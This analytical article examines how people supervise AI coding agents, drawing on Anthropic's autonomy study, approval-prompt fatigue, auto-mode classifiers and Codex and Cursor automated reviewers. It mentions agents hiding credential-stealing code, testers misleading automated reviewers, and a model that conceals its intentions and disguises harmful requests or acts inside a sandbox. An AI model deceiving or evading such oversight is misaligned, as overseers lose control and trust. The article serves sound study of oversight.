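The largest source on supervision is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy, which uses data from its API and from Claude Code. The API data covers agents that thousands of customers have built, but Anthropic has no reliable way to tell which requests belong to the same session, so it analysed each tool call in isolation. Because Claude Code is Anthropic's own product, the researchers could follow whole sessions there, but those sessions are overwhelmingly software work.

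Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API traffic. Claude read each call and the conversation that led to it, then scored the call's risk and autonomy from 1 to 10. A risk of 1 means a mistake would have no consequences, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. Autonomy is low if the agent appears to be following explicit instructions and high if it appears to be operating independently. Anthropic set no fixed criteria for the levels, so the scores are more useful for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Anthropic then grouped similar calls and averaged their scores.

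| What the agents were doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys inside ordinary-looking features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving containers of sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
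| Checking that systems are still running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The first group is probably security tests, since Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts are evaluations. Anthropic also cannot tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real. The researchers checked Claude's labels against internal data where they could, but privacy rules prevented them from reading the customers' calls.

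Claude classified 80% of the tool calls as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. It classified 73% as having some human involvement and 0.8% as irreversible. Software engineering accounted for nearly 50% of the calls, and no other field for more than a few percentage points.

The 73% is probably too high. Anthropic's researchers checked a set of Claude's labels by hand and found that it was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no human involved, but it sometimes found a person where there was none. A conversation can contain human writing without anyone steering it, for example when an agent moderates users' messages. At least about 27% of the calls, or 270,000 in the sample, showed no sign of a person. Some customers may review those actions later in their own systems, which Anthropic cannot see.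 A call could also count towards the 73% without anyone having approved it.

People were less involved in more complex tasks. Claude judged that a person was involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Complex tasks have more steps, so approving each step is less practical and the agent has more chances to make mistakes.

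### What 0.8% amounts to

About 8,000 calls in the sample (0.8%) were irreversible. Many of them were presumably harmless, since Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer. Anthropic does not give the total number of tool calls its API handles, but if it were 100 million a day (an invented figure), the same share would be 800,000 irreversible actions a day.

Longer tasks also carry a higher chance of an irreversible action. If every call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent that made 100 calls would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰). Real calls are not independent, because an agent that emails customers makes many irreversible calls and one that edits code in a sandbox makes almost none. The calculation therefore illustrates how quickly small chances accumulate more than it describes a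 typical agent.

The 0.8% is uncertain, because small labelling errors have a large effect on a rare category. If Claude had wrongly labelled 0.4% of the reversible calls as irreversible, about half of the 8,000 would be mistakes. It could also have missed many irreversible calls, since whether an action is reversible often depends on facts outside the conversation. For example, a company can restore a deleted database if it has a recent backup, but the tool call doesn't show whether it has one.

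A sample of tool calls, like a count of tokens, gives more weight to long jobs. If a coding task takes 200 calls and a refund request takes three, and the two kinds of work produce equal numbers of calls, coding accounts for only about 1.5% of the jobs. Software's share of nearly 50% is a share of calls, so agents in other fields could make up a much larger share of all agents than of calls.

### Longer turns and fewer approvals

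The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. The longest turns grew, with the 99.9th percentile rising from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before declining somewhat. Anthropic suggests the decline was partly because the number of users doubled by mid-February and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more tightly defined work.

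The rise was smooth across model releases. If better models had caused all of it, it should have jumped with each launch, so Anthropic concludes that users were also learning to trust the tool with bigger jobs. But nearly every percentile below the 99th stayed about the same.

Users with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved all of Claude Code's actions in about 20% of sessions. By about 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

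Both increases are measured by users' experience, so they are weaker evidence of change over calendar time. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by the time of the study had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust an agent from the start. The old default also required users to approve each action, so some of the rise may come from people finding a setting they already preferred.

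### Trust or fading oversight?

Anthropic interprets the two increases as a change in how users supervise the agent. In its view, new users approve every action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Data from its own staff provide some support for this. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the staff's hardest tasks doubled, while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

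The agent also sometimes stops itself. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. 11% of its stops were to seek approval or confirmation before acting. These stops help only when the model recognises that it is unsure.

The same data could also mean that experienced users supervise agents less closely than their interruptions suggest. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that these users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. Their reasons for interrupting mostly had little to do with danger. In 32% of cases, they were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much. In another 14%, they either had enough help already or wanted to take the next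 step themselves. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more often just because they take on harder tasks.

Two independent surveys from 2026 help decide between these readings. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers who use coding agents. The paper distinguishes reviewing the code an agent writes from reviewing the actions it takes along the way, such as running a command or reading a file that contains passwords. Those actions may leave no trace in the finished code.

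- 57% of the developers watched the agent's output and intervened when necessary.
- 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, but only 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.
- 64% often approved at least one of seven types of action without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for using the internet or outside services.
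- 20% logged or audited what their agents did.

Of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and Wu and colleagues found no sign that they used more safeguards.

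Knowing about the dangers didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who had heard of a security or privacy incident involving agents, or of a worrying practice, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users probably hear of more incidents and also approve more requests, but most of the difference remained after Wu's team adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

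In the other survey, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered questions about permission requests. Of these, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 69.2% interrupted or redirected the agent when necessary.

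Neither sample is representative, and both rely on people describing their own habits, probably generously. Wu's team also discarded about two-thirds of its 583 submissions, mostly because people had answered too quickly. With those limits, the surveys support part of each reading. Most developers still supervise their agents, but they mainly watch whether the work is going in the right direction and pay less attention to whether a particular command could do damage.

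### Why approval prompts wear out

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). The figure was 93% in Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026), which attributed it to "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

A user who approves 97% of requests may still be checking each one carefully, since 97% of them may be harmless. Anthropic agrees that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. It contrasts the 3% of prompts that users reject with the 39% of plans they reject when Claude proposes an approach before starting. The gap may be a sign of inattention, but a plan also gives people much more to disagree with than a command does.

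A developer who receives 200 approval prompts in a day and spends 15 seconds on each would spend 50 minutes reading them, almost always to say yes. Reading them does not always help, because prompts show the command but not its effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of running a project's setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever the script contains. The paper analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had played a part in 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything, and in 31 the prompt did not tell the user enough (a few reports involved both). These are all cases that went wrong, so they do not show how often approval prevents harm.

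Many users had already turned off some or all of the permission prompts. By mid-2026, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks off, and 62% of users had at some point used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. The 62% overstates the risk, because one click may cover a single harmless command. But almost half of the people who use Claude Code in a terminal had set up standing permissions for shell commands. Anthropic found that many of these permissions let the agent run any Python or Node program, which is practically the same as allowing every command.

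Manual approval doesn't cover everything an agent does. According to Anthropic's documentation page *Choose a permission mode*, Claude Code can read any file in its working folder without asking, even in manual mode. In Salerno's survey, 61.7% of respondents said they would never grant an agent access to sensitive data. Any of them who use Claude Code on a project with a database password in its settings file may already have given it that access.

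### Changing the default

Claude Code originally required approval by default for every file change and shell command. In March 2026 Anthropic introduced auto mode, in which a second model, the classifier, decides whether each action may go ahead. Auto mode was at first an optional preview for Team plan customers, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. On 14 August, it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans.

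The classifier checks for actions that are irreversible or destructive, or that reach outside the user's own systems. If it blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. Users and administrators can choose another mode.

Anthropic justified the change partly with its own experiment, in which 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands inserted into their prompts and the classifier caught 89%. The testers were working in a mock environment, though, where nothing of their own was at risk.

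On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Administrators at large companies were to receive notice before their default changed. By early December, Claude Code's documentation listed auto mode as the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and in Microsoft's VS Code editor, with no plan restriction in the latest versions.

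The classifier adds a check to the quarter of sessions that used to start with checks off, but for people who read every prompt, it removes their judgement from nearly every action. Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of changes to high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still recommended that people review such changes themselves. A default mostly affects people who never open the settings, and they are probably the least likely to follow that advice.

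Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that auto mode users on business plans send colleagues about 25% more proposed code changes, and agents that run longer use more tokens. This incentive makes outside testing of the classifier more valuable, though it isn't evidence that the classifier is unsafe.

### Codex and Cursor

| Product | What runs without asking by default | Who decides on the rest |
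|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Most reading, and whatever the classifier allows | The classifier, then the user after repeated blocks |
| Codex | Reading files, editing in the project folder and running local commands in a sandbox | The user |
| Cursor, for new users | Actions on an approved list or in a sandbox, and whatever an automated reviewer allows | The automated reviewer, and sometimes the user |

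Codex has kept the most cautious default of the three. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, it works inside a sandbox with network access off and asks the user before going beyond those limits. Connected apps can mark tools as destructive, and calls to those tools always need approval. In September 2026, OpenAI's documentation still recommended asking for approval for most tasks, and desktop users had to enable automated review or full access in the settings before selecting either.

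OpenAI's own staff have mostly moved away from that default. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that by the end of April 2026, most of the tokens they generated in the Codex desktop application came from sessions with automated review. The paper illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user without automated review. The reviewing model approved 713 and refused seven. After those seven refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue in four cases and stopped to ask a person in three.

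Trębacz and colleagues warn that automated review does not guarantee security, because testers found ways to mislead it. It also does not address a model that hides its intentions, since such a model could make a harmful request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. They too had seen users who were frustrated with the prompts switch to full access or allow every command that begins with "python".

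Cursor now also uses a model to review agents' actions by default for new users. The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it checks, and about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once, according to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, which Cursor published. Those rates show that the reviewer rarely interrupts people, but not how many dangerous actions it lets through.

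Yan's *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) is the main independent comparison of these methods. In the experiment, 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions, some of which went beyond what the user had asked for. They approved actions one at a time, relied on an automated reviewer or wrote rules in advance. According to Salerno and colleagues, the written rules blocked less overreach than either other method. People set most of the rules to "ask", which meant they were still prompted to decide, and they explicitly approved most of the overreach that occurred. This supports the vendors' view that individual approvals are unreliable. But Yan also cites a test in which automated systems missed some overreach when the user's request was deliberately ambiguous, as real requests often are.

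### Requiring a person in the loop

Anthropic argues from its findings that regulators should not require people to approve every action, since this would add friction without necessarily making agents safer. It thinks the priority should be that people can monitor an agent effectively and intervene. The evidence on approval prompts supports its case against mandatory approval. But effective monitoring requires people to know what an agent has done, and only a fifth of the developers in Wu's study kept or checked a record. When her team asked what would persuade developers to grant agents more autonomy, more than half of the answers involved firm limits, visible actions or ways to undo them.

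Nearly all of this evidence comes from programming, where tests and version history make supervision unusually easy. In law, medicine or finance, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. Pan and colleagues found that most company agents run for at most ten steps before a person steps in, but this limit may not help much because that person may be a customer.

Office workers who started with auto mode in October may therefore have fewer ways to catch a mistake than the programmers whose sessions Anthropic used to test it. Anthropic does not seem to have published how often the classifier blocks the office workers' agents or how often these workers check the results.
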